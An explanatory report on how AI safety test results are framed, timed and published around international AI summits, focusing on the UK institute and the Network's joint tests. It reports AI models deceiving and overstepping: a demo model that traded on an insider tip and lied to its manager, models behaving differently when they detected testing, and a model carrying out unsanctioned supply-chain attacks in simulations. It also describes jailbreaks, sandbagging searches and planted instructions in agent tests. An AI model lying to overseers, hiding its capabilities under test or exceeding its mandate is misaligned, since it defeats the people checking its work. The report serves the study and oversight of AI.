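# How technical AI safety findings are shaped for summits and international negotiations

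## From a safety test to a diplomatic text: the actors, the steps and the terms

Technical AI safety findings are results about what AI models can do, how well their safeguards hold and what risks follow. Some come from evaluations, structured tests of a model's abilities or safeguards. Others come from scientific assessments, expert reports that judge the state of existing research for decision-makers without doing new research. Governments have held international meetings on AI since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Many findings have come out shortly before one of these meetings. Delegates then negotiate a joint text, usually a declaration without legal force.

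People who turn a safety test result into a diplomatic text have to decide which question to ask, when to publish, which words to use and what to leave out. No experiment can settle these decisions. Negotiators on climate, the ozone layer and nuclear testing faced the same problem decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from scholars of environmental treaties.

### Who produces findings, and who receives them

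Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and publish some of their findings. Governments test advanced models through public bodies called AI safety institutes. The British one, UK AISI, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the US AI Safety Institute. Both belong to the Network, a group of institutes that launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025.

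Expert panels review what others have published. The two that matter most for AI are the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which must report every year. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the UN's use of such panels to 1955, when the General Assembly set up a committee to assess the effects of atomic radiation and left safety standards to other bodies. Diplomats now call such work "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive", meaning that it informs a choice without recommending one. Velasco and colleagues argue that separating assessment from regulation consistently makes a panel more credible. The word "consistently" deserves some caution, because their evidence is a short survey of existing panels and Velasco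 heads AI policy at a UN office.

Safety findings go to summits, UN meetings and treaty conferences, whose participants need different things from them. A summit delegation may want one sentence for a declaration, whereas treaty negotiators may need a number they can write into a binding limit.

Companies take part in both the testing and the diplomacy. *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), by the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), describes large technology firms as practising their own statecraft. Microsoft, for instance, has teams in New York, Geneva, Paris, Brussels and Washington to deal with the UN, the EU and other international bodies. One firm can therefore supply the model being tested, comment on the draft result and send people to the meeting where the result is presented.

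### Seven steps

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) describes a research project on why some environmental assessments changed policy and others did not. The research team began by studying the content of the reports. Midway through, they concluded that this was the wrong focus in almost every case, because influence depended on the dealings among scientists, officials and other parties before and after publication.

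For an AI finding, those dealings fall roughly into seven steps, which can overlap. The first is commissioning, when whoever frames the question decides which data will be collected. A government that asks whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon will get an answer about biological weapons, not about job losses.

The next step is to choose the evidence. A tester picks models and tasks, while a panel picks studies, sets a cut-off date and decides whether to trust results that companies report about themselves.

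Testing and drafting involve judgment as well as technical work, because somebody has to turn a log of test runs into a statement. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in three runs out of ten. The tester can report either that the model succeeded 30% of the time or that it is able to do the task, and both are correct. Panel authors make a similar choice between "could", "may" and "is likely to".

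Officials and companies then review the draft. A company may catch a real error, such as a test of an outdated version of its model. It may also ask the tester to cut a detail that would help attackers, or one that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders will struggle to tell which it was. Removing a model's name or moving a caveat to an appendix can change the message without altering any numbers. Governments have more power over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, because they approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line.

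The release date is a separate decision. According to Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, information can fail to influence anyone if it arrives too early or too late in the life of an issue. Publishing a result on the eve of a summit puts it in front of ministers but leaves critics little time to check it. Delaying publication by a week avoids an awkward opening session for the host.

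Presentation covers the headline, the comparison and the speaker. Busy delegates are more likely to read a summary than a methods section, so a caveat that appears only in the methods section may never reach them.

During the negotiation, drafters decide whether to mention the finding at all and, if so, which verb to use. In UN resolutions, "welcomes" expresses approval of a report, while "takes note of" acknowledges it without expressing approval or disapproval, as the General Assembly confirmed in 2001.

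### One pass rate, three headlines

An invented case shows how much room presentation leaves. An institute sends 200 dangerous requests to Model A, from country X, and wraps each in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model passes when it refuses. It refuses 140 times, a pass rate of 70%. The previous version of Model A managed 50% on the same requests, and Model B, from country Y, managed 84%. The institute's press office could write any of these:

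- Model A helps with three in ten dangerous requests.
- Model A's refusal rate climbs from 50% to 70%.
- Country X's model gives dangerous help almost twice as often as country Y's.

All three headlines are true. The first compares the model with perfection, the second with its own past performance and the third with a foreign rival. If the institute had also tested Model C, another model from country Y, and it had refused only 62% of the time, using C instead of B would reverse the international comparison.

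The pass rates are also subject to sampling error. With 200 requests, the 95% margin around a 70% pass rate is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 percentage points either way. The margin is wider for the gap between two models, roughly 8 points for A against B and 9 for A against C. Model B's 14-point lead over A is therefore unlikely to be luck, but A's 8-point lead over C could be. A delegate also can't learn from any headline on the list whether the 60 answers that got through would have helped an attacker more than a web search.

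Politicization is the shaping or selective use of findings to serve a party's interests, beyond what the evidence supports. Choosing a headline is not politicization in itself, because someone has to choose one. But country Y's institute would be politicizing its findings if it tested all three models, published only the results for A and B, and announced that country X's models are unsafe. It would have hidden a result and generalized from one model to all of country X's models.

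Overstating doubt can serve a political purpose, just as overstating danger can. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Britain, which maintained in early talks on acid rain and North Sea pollution that the evidence was inconclusive and no action was necessary. Motives are hard to prove in such cases, but an outsider can check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence if that evidence is public.

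### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A finding can pass through all seven steps undistorted and still persuade no one. Cash and colleagues explain this with three judgements that users make about information. It is salient if it is relevant to the choices an actor faces, credible if the actor perceives it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if the actor perceives the process behind it as unbiased and as politically and procedurally fair. Clark and colleagues use nearly the same definitions and stress that a legitimate process must have considered stakeholders' concerns and insights.

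All three depend on the audience, so the same report can have them in London and lack them in Beijing. Most users cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by who took part, which organisation ran the work, and whether "interests" seemed to decide the result. Suspicion is stronger between governments. Clark and colleagues summarise a school of international relations scholars who expect national policymakers to discount foreign information because they assume other states produce it to gain an advantage. These scholars expect this most where security or economic concerns are at stake, and AI raises both.

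Doing well on two counts does not make up for failing on the third. Cash and colleagues point to the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention. The parties largely ignored it. The early IPCC worked hard to be credible, using peer review and vetting participants, but still ran into trouble when participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved.

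Relevance, credibility and fairness can conflict because the same rules about who takes part, and when, affect all three. If officials help to set the questions, the answers become more relevant to them, but outsiders start to wonder whether politics shaped the science. Excluding officials protects credibility but makes an irrelevant report more likely. An AI institute that works closely with a company gets deeper access to its model, and so a better test, but appears less independent. If the institute invites twenty countries to design the test, they will see it as fairer, but it may not be ready in time for the summit.

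The conflict can be avoided. In south-west Nebraska, where farms depend on a shrinking aquifer, a local water district and a county farm adviser have organised groundwater modelling since the 1970s. Farmers and state managers set the questions, federal geologists provided the modelling and peer review, and the district and the adviser answered to voters, state agencies and a university at once. Cash and colleagues judge that this arrangement met the threshold on all three counts, but admit that they have found no general formula for doing so.

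This framework came out of case studies, and Clark and colleagues present their book as exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, object that the concepts are hazy and carry a variety of meanings. The terms also vary between papers. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* credits Cash and colleagues with a framework of "quality, relevance, and legitimacy", but quality is not the same as being believed. The framework also risks circularity, because if the only sign that a report lacked legitimacy is that governments ignored it, the framework can explain any outcome after the fact. It is useful only where there is separate evidence of what the users thought, such as an objection on the record or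 a refusal to sign.

### Science diplomacy and epistemic communities

In 2010 the Royal Society and the AAAS used the term "science in diplomacy" for scientific advice that informs foreign policy objectives. They also defined "diplomacy for science", in which diplomats help researchers cooperate across borders, and "science for diplomacy", in which scientific cooperation improves relations between countries. People kept mixing up the three terms, and in 2025 the two organisations replaced them with "science impacting diplomacy", which covers science in diplomacy and science for diplomacy, and "diplomacy impacting science".

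The revision suits AI findings better than the original did because it covers both science impacting diplomacy, as when a test result alters a declaration, and diplomacy impacting science, as when the institute times a publication to fit the summit calendar. The original's "science in diplomacy" had no place for the second case. The 2025 version also no longer assumes that science diplomacy serves the common good, and treats it as a tool that states and companies use for their own ends. Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025), in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, think that even this oversimplifies the realities of power and expertise. Peter Gluckman and Vaughan Turekian, whose argument is summarised in Koi Tū Centre for Informed Futures' *Rewiring science diplomacy*, see a "transactional" mode emerging, in which governments treat science and technology as strategic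 assets.

The political scientist Peter Haas defines an epistemic community as a group of experts who agree on the science and also share norms, values and policy goals. The standard example is the atmospheric scientists who raised the alarm about the ozone layer. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, Haas contrasts such communities with government-appointed experts, who "tend to offer the advice that policymakers want". Staff at a government AI institute look more like the appointed experts. Researchers who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and agree on what to do about it, come closer to an epistemic community, but they are one camp in a field that, as Velasco and colleagues note, has no scientific consensus yet on what impact AI can have. Their shared goals also make it easy for opponents to accuse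 them of bias. In *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics*, Haas (2018) observes that scientists have authority because of the benefits people believe they provide, and those beliefs can lapse.

### Independence and government involvement

The comparative evidence for making experts fully independent of the governments that appoint them is mixed. Andresen and colleagues reviewed scientific advisory committees in six environmental regimes, the sets of rules and procedures that states build around a shared problem. The regimes covered whaling, climate, ozone, biodiversity, acid rain and the North Sea. Scientists needed autonomy while they produced the knowledge, and governments needed some involvement in turning it into advice they would accept. Rich countries tended to value the autonomy, while governments in the Global South often saw "autonomous" science as science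 by the North for the North and asked for political control at the final stage. Andresen and colleagues conclude that highly contested global issues require some such control. Haas is more critical of its effects, and calls the IPCC slow and cumbersome by design.

Committee design mattered in these six cases, but Andresen and colleagues call it "seldom decisive". Scientists had long agreed about ozone depletion and biodiversity loss, yet governments followed the advice only on ozone, where few companies made the harmful chemicals and substitutes were readily available. On whaling, the member states banned commercial hunting in 1982, although their own scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach.

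Governments gave the ozone panels more freedom partly because they disagreed less about ozone. The panels' success therefore cannot show what the same freedom would achieve on an issue where states are rivals.

### The meetings

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, Seoul
- 20–21 November 2024: first meeting of the Network, San Francisco
- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
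- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- July 2026: first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva
- 2027 (scheduled): next AI summit, Geneva
- 2027 (scheduled): second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, New York

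## The UK institute's test results before the 2024 Seoul summit

The AI Seoul Summit, hosted jointly by South Korea and the United Kingdom, opened on 21 May 2024. The day before, UK AISI published its first technical test results in a blog post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). Its staff had tested five publicly available large language models in April. The institute that chose the questions, ran the tests and picked the publication date was part of a government co-hosting the summit.

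### What the institute tested

The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a short piece of text hidden behind a security puzzle. AISI used 83 public challenges written for high-school students and 12 written for university students. It added 10 private ones because the models might have seen solutions to the public challenges in training. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in three tries. The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level set. On the university set, they could sometimes reverse-engineer a file but made no progress on the other kinds of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges, which makes memorised solutions an unlikely explanation. The university set is small, so each challenge moves its score by 8 percentage points.

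Experts wrote over 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, which the models answered in free text. The human comparison group had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as this group, but the Green model was marginally weaker and the Yellow model gave more incomplete or partly complete answers.

Another language model graded the answers. On a set that AISI had held back for checking, less than 1% of the time did the model pass an answer that humans had marked wrong, but it was much less reliable on partly correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.52 between the grader and humans, compared with 0.8 between humans. Yellow's shortfall was largely in those partial grades. AISI reported the shortfall with p < 0.001, but a p-value reflects sampling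 error and is calculated as if the grades were correct, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

The agent tests measured whether a model could finish digital tasks, mostly software engineering, without supervision. Short tasks would take a human expert less than an hour, and long ones more than four hours and up to 20. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed under 10% of the short tasks, and AISI did not try it on the long ones (although one sentence in the post lists it among the models tested on both). AISI concluded that "no current models" could tackle long tasks, which is a broad claim given that it tested only two models on them.

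Finally, AISI tested the safeguards of four models, leaving out Yellow. Testers asked harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set. Most models usually refused when asked directly, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. The testers then wrote a simple jailbreak for each model, after which every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. AISI also asked the jailbroken models harmless questions on similar subjects and saw no substantial drop in accuracy, so the harmful answers may well have been correct.

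Counting success over five attempts greatly raises the headline figure. If a model complies with a share p of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it complies at least once in five with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, so a single-attempt rate of 37% becomes 90%. Real attempts on the same question are not independent, so this is only an illustration. AISI also measured the first attempt, but stressed the five-attempt result in its written summary. That result is a fair measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but a poor guide to how often a single request succeeds.

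### The announcement and the coverage

In February 2024, AISI listed the effects of AI on individuals and society among its testing priorities. The results it posted in May, which delegates could read before the Seoul summit, covered hacking, laboratory knowledge, autonomy and jailbreaks, but not bias, persuasion or any other effects on individuals and society.

AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which its chair Ian Hogarth published on the same day, presented the results "in the run-up" to Seoul alongside a new San Francisco office, a partnership with Canada and the interim International Scientific Report. It also included Inspect, the institute's testing software, which AISI had released as open source some weeks earlier. Hogarth called the safety testing "Product 1". He also used the report to argue for a network of institutes, so the results also served as evidence that such an institute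 could produce something.

The trade-press article *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, in Computer Weekly, put the new office in the headline and the test results further down. It included AISI's statement that it does not certify any model as safe or unsafe. It also reported that none of the five models could do longer tasks without human oversight, although AISI had tested only two of them on such tasks.

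Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* opened with the safeguard findings. Its reporter correctly wrote that AISI had tested the jailbreaks on four models, and gave the compliance rate over five attempts as 90–100%. But the article ended by suggesting that language models were probably not much help to cyber-attackers. AISI had not concluded this, and had warned that the public challenges might not cover the most relevant skills. The article also said the four models were among the "most used" chatbots. AISI had written only that they came from major labs and were in public use, and it had withheld their names, so readers could not check the claim.

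### For and against the colours

AISI gave no reason in the post for hiding the names, and declined to reveal them when the results came out. Its earlier policy may partly explain why. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute said it would publish only "a select portion" of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It also kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

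The most persuasive argument for anonymity is that it helped AISI keep its access to models. AISI had no legal power to demand a model, so a company that expected a bad headline just before a summit could stop cooperating. According to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised this voluntary arrangement three days before the release, and Politico had reported that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access they had agreed to. The argument is weaker for these tests because the models were public and the jailbreaks used only the standard interface open to any developer.

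There was also a technical reason not to rank the models. AISI had written a different jailbreak for each one, so a low score could reflect a weak model or a well-made attack. The security argument for withholding the models' names is weaker. Naming the most vulnerable model would have saved attackers some time, but the attacks were so basic that attackers could have tried every popular chatbot anyway. Withholding the prompts did far more to protect the public.

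But anonymity made the results nearly useless to customers. A business could not find out whether it was using Green, the model that answered more than a quarter of one set of harmful questions without a jailbreak. Green's developer could let everyone assume the model was somebody else's. Outside researchers had HarmBench and the student hacking challenges, but they could not repeat those tests without knowing which models to run. Nobody could check a year later whether the developers had fixed the problems.

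The long-standing compromise in software security is to tell the company about a flaw first and publish the details after the company has had time to fix it. UK AISI explored how to adapt that practice to AI safeguards in September 2025. Nothing about the May 2024 results seems to rule out handling them the same way.

### What companies saw before publication

AISI wrote that it had given each developer detailed findings about its own model. It did not say whether any developer had read the post in draft or asked for changes. Research directors and government experts reviewed the work internally, and the institute was still setting up an external panel to review future publications.

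AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes more of the procedure. When AISI tests an unreleased model, it aims to report back to the company before the launch. Staff use code names for each company and each exercise. They draft a report, including the "headline statements to be expected", before they get access to the model, and research directors and outside advisers review the draft. AISI compares this to preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Drafting the report first should make it harder to tailor a headline to a summit afterwards, but outsiders could verify that only if AISI published the drafts. AISI did not state whether it had worked this way in April.

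Neither the February policy nor the October post gives companies a right to comment on a publication or block it, but the exception for proprietary information gives them grounds to ask AISI to leave something out. AISI has not published a record of such requests. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. By then it had evaluated 16 models, and the May post had covered fewer than a third as many.

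### The risk paper before Bletchley

The British government had used similar timing seven months earlier. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, it published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on what advanced models could do and what might go wrong. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI risk the next day. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the government's press release for the paper and the speech, stated that the paper would inform "next week's" discussions. The package also included two other reports, one drawing on intelligence assessments and the other setting out scenarios to 2030.

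The discussion paper mostly reviewed existing research. It acknowledged that some experts considered the risks overstated, but said that it had focused on "evidence for risks", and it concluded that more research was necessary. That conclusion may well have been right, but the government had framed the paper's question and was already preparing an institute to do the research, which it launched a week later.

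Eight outside experts commented on the draft, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. The UK government said the paper did not represent their views or government policy, so nobody had to defend it. Even so, the government's chair's statement from the summit cited the paper as an initial step towards a shared understanding of the risks. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, noted criticism of the summit's "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks" and thought Sunak had reinforced that focus with the speech and the paper.

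At Bletchley the new institute also showed demonstrations to delegates. In one, by Apollo Research, a model managing an imaginary share portfolio acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. When AISI published summaries in February 2024, it said the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, and "not to present robust evaluations research". The Seoul results were a clear improvement because they included sample sizes, human baselines and error rates for the grader, which gave sceptical readers details they could challenge.

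### A new name and a report on trends

The institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. Judging by the May 2024 results, its published testing had already leaned towards security. The clearest change since Bletchley is in its work on social effects. One early demonstration dealt with bias in career advice. A model told a teenager with affluent parents to become a diplomat 93% of the time, and an otherwise identical teenager with less affluent parents 13% of the time. By late 2025, the institute's main report covered persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure under social effects, but not bias.

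That report, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out on 18 December 2025 and pooled two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It showed less about individual models than the colours had, because most of its charts track only the best score any model had reached by a given date. These charts suit readers who want to know how fast the technology is advancing, and they give no company or country a ranking to object to. But they don't show when a new model does worse than its predecessor, because the best score so far can never fall.

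*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release for the report, includes a disclaimer that the findings are "not intended to make policy recommendations" and are neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk today. The disclaimer applies the "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive" rule, which the institute largely followed.

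The press office announced a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time that testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and attributed this to progress "between model generations". AISI had compared two systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse only. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. AISI had also warned that progress was much more limited for some systems and for other kinds of misuse. The press release did mention that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies, but it did not make clear that the 40-fold figure came from one pair of systems.

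The press release made a smaller change to AISI's findings on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. AISI had searched over 2,700 test transcripts and detected no model sandbagging unprompted, but cautioned that its monitors might have missed it. In a few cases, models had detected that they were being tested and acted differently. According to the press release, no models had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

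### Naming the models

AISI now usually names the model when it reports on only one. AISI and its US counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI named both models in blog posts, the first on 19 November 2024 and the second a month later, about a year before it left model names out of the Trends Report.

Results from 2026 show that the 2024 scores are a poor guide to current models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended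 one.

AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI tested all three with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the public versions would behave differently. In chemistry and biology, the 2024 models roughly matched the experts, but by late 2025 the best models beat them by up to 60%.

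Naming a tested model makes it possible to hold its developer to the result. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, could tell SecurityWeek readers which company's models had won. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities. Nobody could have run a similar check on the Purple model, because the institute did not disclose its name.

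Naming developers does not seem to have lost the institute its access, since it could hardly have tested OpenAI's models with the safeguards off without OpenAI's help. A hacking record may be good publicity for a developer, but in September 2026 AISI also reported a result that a developer would probably mind more, which was that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

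### Summit dates and launch dates

| Release | Date | Nearby event | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI* risk paper | 25 October 2023 | Bletchley summit, a week later | No new tests |
| First test results | 20 May 2024 | Seoul summit, the next day | Colours |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluation | 19 November 2024 | First meeting of the Network, the next day; recent model upgrade | Named |
| o1 evaluation | 18 December 2024 | Model launch | Named |
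| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | 18 December 2025 | None | Unnamed |
| Mythos Preview evaluation | April 2026 | Model announcement on 7 April | Named |
| Kimi K3 assessment | July 2026 | Model launch on 16 July | Named |
| Zero Energy results | 1 December 2026 | New OpenAI models | Named |

The government's own announcements tied the first two releases to summits. The November 2024 evaluation could have been timed to a diplomatic meeting or a model launch. Two months earlier, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had predicted that summits and Network meetings would be key venues for sharing test results, perhaps with some details anonymised. By 2026 model launches had more influence on when results were published. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) appeared within weeks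 of the Chinese model's release. Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AISI's blog published a post about testing methods but no new model scores.

If the institute publishes its results when models launch, defenders get a warning while it is still useful, and the host government's agenda doesn't affect the timing. But the company then chooses the date, and the institute's findings can become part of the launch publicity.

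Diplomats can also end up working from outdated estimates. In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* disclosed in May 2026 that the institute had cut its internal estimate to 4.7 months in February, the month of the New Delhi summit. Unless British officials told them privately, delegates at the summit were still using the eight-month estimate.

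## Joint tests by the international network of institutes

In a joint test, several governments have to agree on the prompts, settings and grading that a single institute's staff would otherwise decide themselves. The Network began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute list the US as chair and three areas of work: AI-generated content, testing, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The Network has published three joint testing exercises, each timed to a meeting.

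| | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each half, unnamed |
| Benchmarks | GSM8K (school maths), SQuAD2.0 (reading), MMMLU (multilingual ability) | Parts of AILuminate, AnswerCarefully and CyberSecEval; Cybench and a French hacking set | Tasks mostly from public benchmarks; Cybench and InterCode for hacking |
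| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Main scores | Maths 94.8–96.4%, reading 73.3–82.7% | None in Paris; later, 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | Safe conduct in about 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks |
| Stated limits | One model, benchmarks too easy | Single runs, few human graders, imperfect translation | Small samples, simulated tools, translation errors |

### One model, three scores

The pilot deliberately used easy tests. In *A Pilot Testing Exercise*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) conceded that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that good models score too high for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. The three lead institutes wanted to know whether they would get the same results from the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and at first they did not.

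On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step through a new one. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but the US scored the model at 96.4% and Singapore at 89.9%. The UK scored it at 94.8%.

A test can mark a model wrong on a problem it can solve. Suppose a model is asked how much a baker earns by selling 240 rolls at $5 each. It writes out its working and ends with "$1,200.00". A small program called a parser then extracts the final number and compares it with the stored answer, 1200. If the parser is not programmed to handle the comma and decimals, it may read the answer as 200 or 00 and mark it wrong. The length limit can cause a similar error. Institutes cap the number of tokens (short chunks of text) that a model may produce, and if the working runs past the cap, the text stops before the answer. The parser may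 then extract the last number in the text, such as 240.

The three institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to parsing and token limits. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which lowered the model's apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%. About six in ten of the errors in Singapore's first result therefore came from the test rather than the model. If Singapore had published alone, its readers would have had no second score to compare with the first and so no such reason to suspect a problem.

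The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, and there was no bug to fix. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US told the model to reason first, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The UK's score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the US score is closer to what a determined user would get. Debugging cannot settle which score belongs in a report to ministers, so the institutes have to negotiate it. A government that wanted a rival's model to look weak could choose the basic prompt without falsifying anything.

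Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US used English worked examples in its prompts for every language, which may explain part of the difference.

### Translated questions and machine graders

For the second exercise, members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and on privacy they were weaker in English than in other languages.

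A prompt can test something different when it is used in another language or country. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which is fairly harmless. Another prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there regardless of how well it was translated.

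Another language model graded the answers first, then human graders checked them and had the final say. The human check made a large difference in the Japanese results. Out of 400 answers by one model, the machine grader accepted 359 and the humans 319. In all 40 disagreements, the machine had accepted an answer that the humans rejected, so it missed almost half of the 81 answers they found unacceptable. For the other model, the machine accepted 389 answers and the humans 370. The better model therefore led by 7.5 percentage points under machine grading and by nearly 13 under human grading.

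The automated grader most often erred on answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. Human graders also had trouble with borderline cases. A French and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the detail was enough to act on. The Japanese team noted that human graders could see the model's identity and the automated grader's verdict while they worked, which may have influenced them.

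The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' short report for the Paris summit, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), contained lessons but no scores, so delegates did not see these figures. The full report followed in June. According to the short report, human reviewers disagreed with the machine's grades especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures fit that lesson poorly. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%, Mandarin at 10.6% and Farsi at 8.9%, while Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5%. Japanese and Mandarin are not short of training data. Stricter reviewers in some countries could explain the pattern just as well.

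### When a failure looks like safety

The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. Some were requests to commit fraud. Others were innocent requests in which the agent came across a planted malicious instruction, or a password that it should have left out of a message.

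An agent passed if it refused the fraud, ignored the planted instruction or handled the sensitive data properly. It failed if it did harm, refused an innocent request or could not complete one. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and the French team called an overall rate "extremely difficult to interpret".

On data leaks, the weaker model, Model B, scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were worse at operating the tools in Farsi, so they often failed to finish the harmful task. The better score was therefore not a sign of good safeguards in Farsi, and the team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

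Two machine graders disagreed with the humans on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. They were more lenient in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would fix their scores.

In the hacking half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia varied one setting at a time on two open models, E and F. With standard settings, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks and 11% of the harder Cybench tasks. Changing the prompt, removing a tool or doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made little difference. Faults in the test environment affected 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

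The list of key findings from this work and the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, both swap the results for Models E and F. According to the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and Model F hardly changed. This mistake is easy to make when models are identified only by letters. Outsiders would struggle to spot it, though developers who recognised their own model could have objected.

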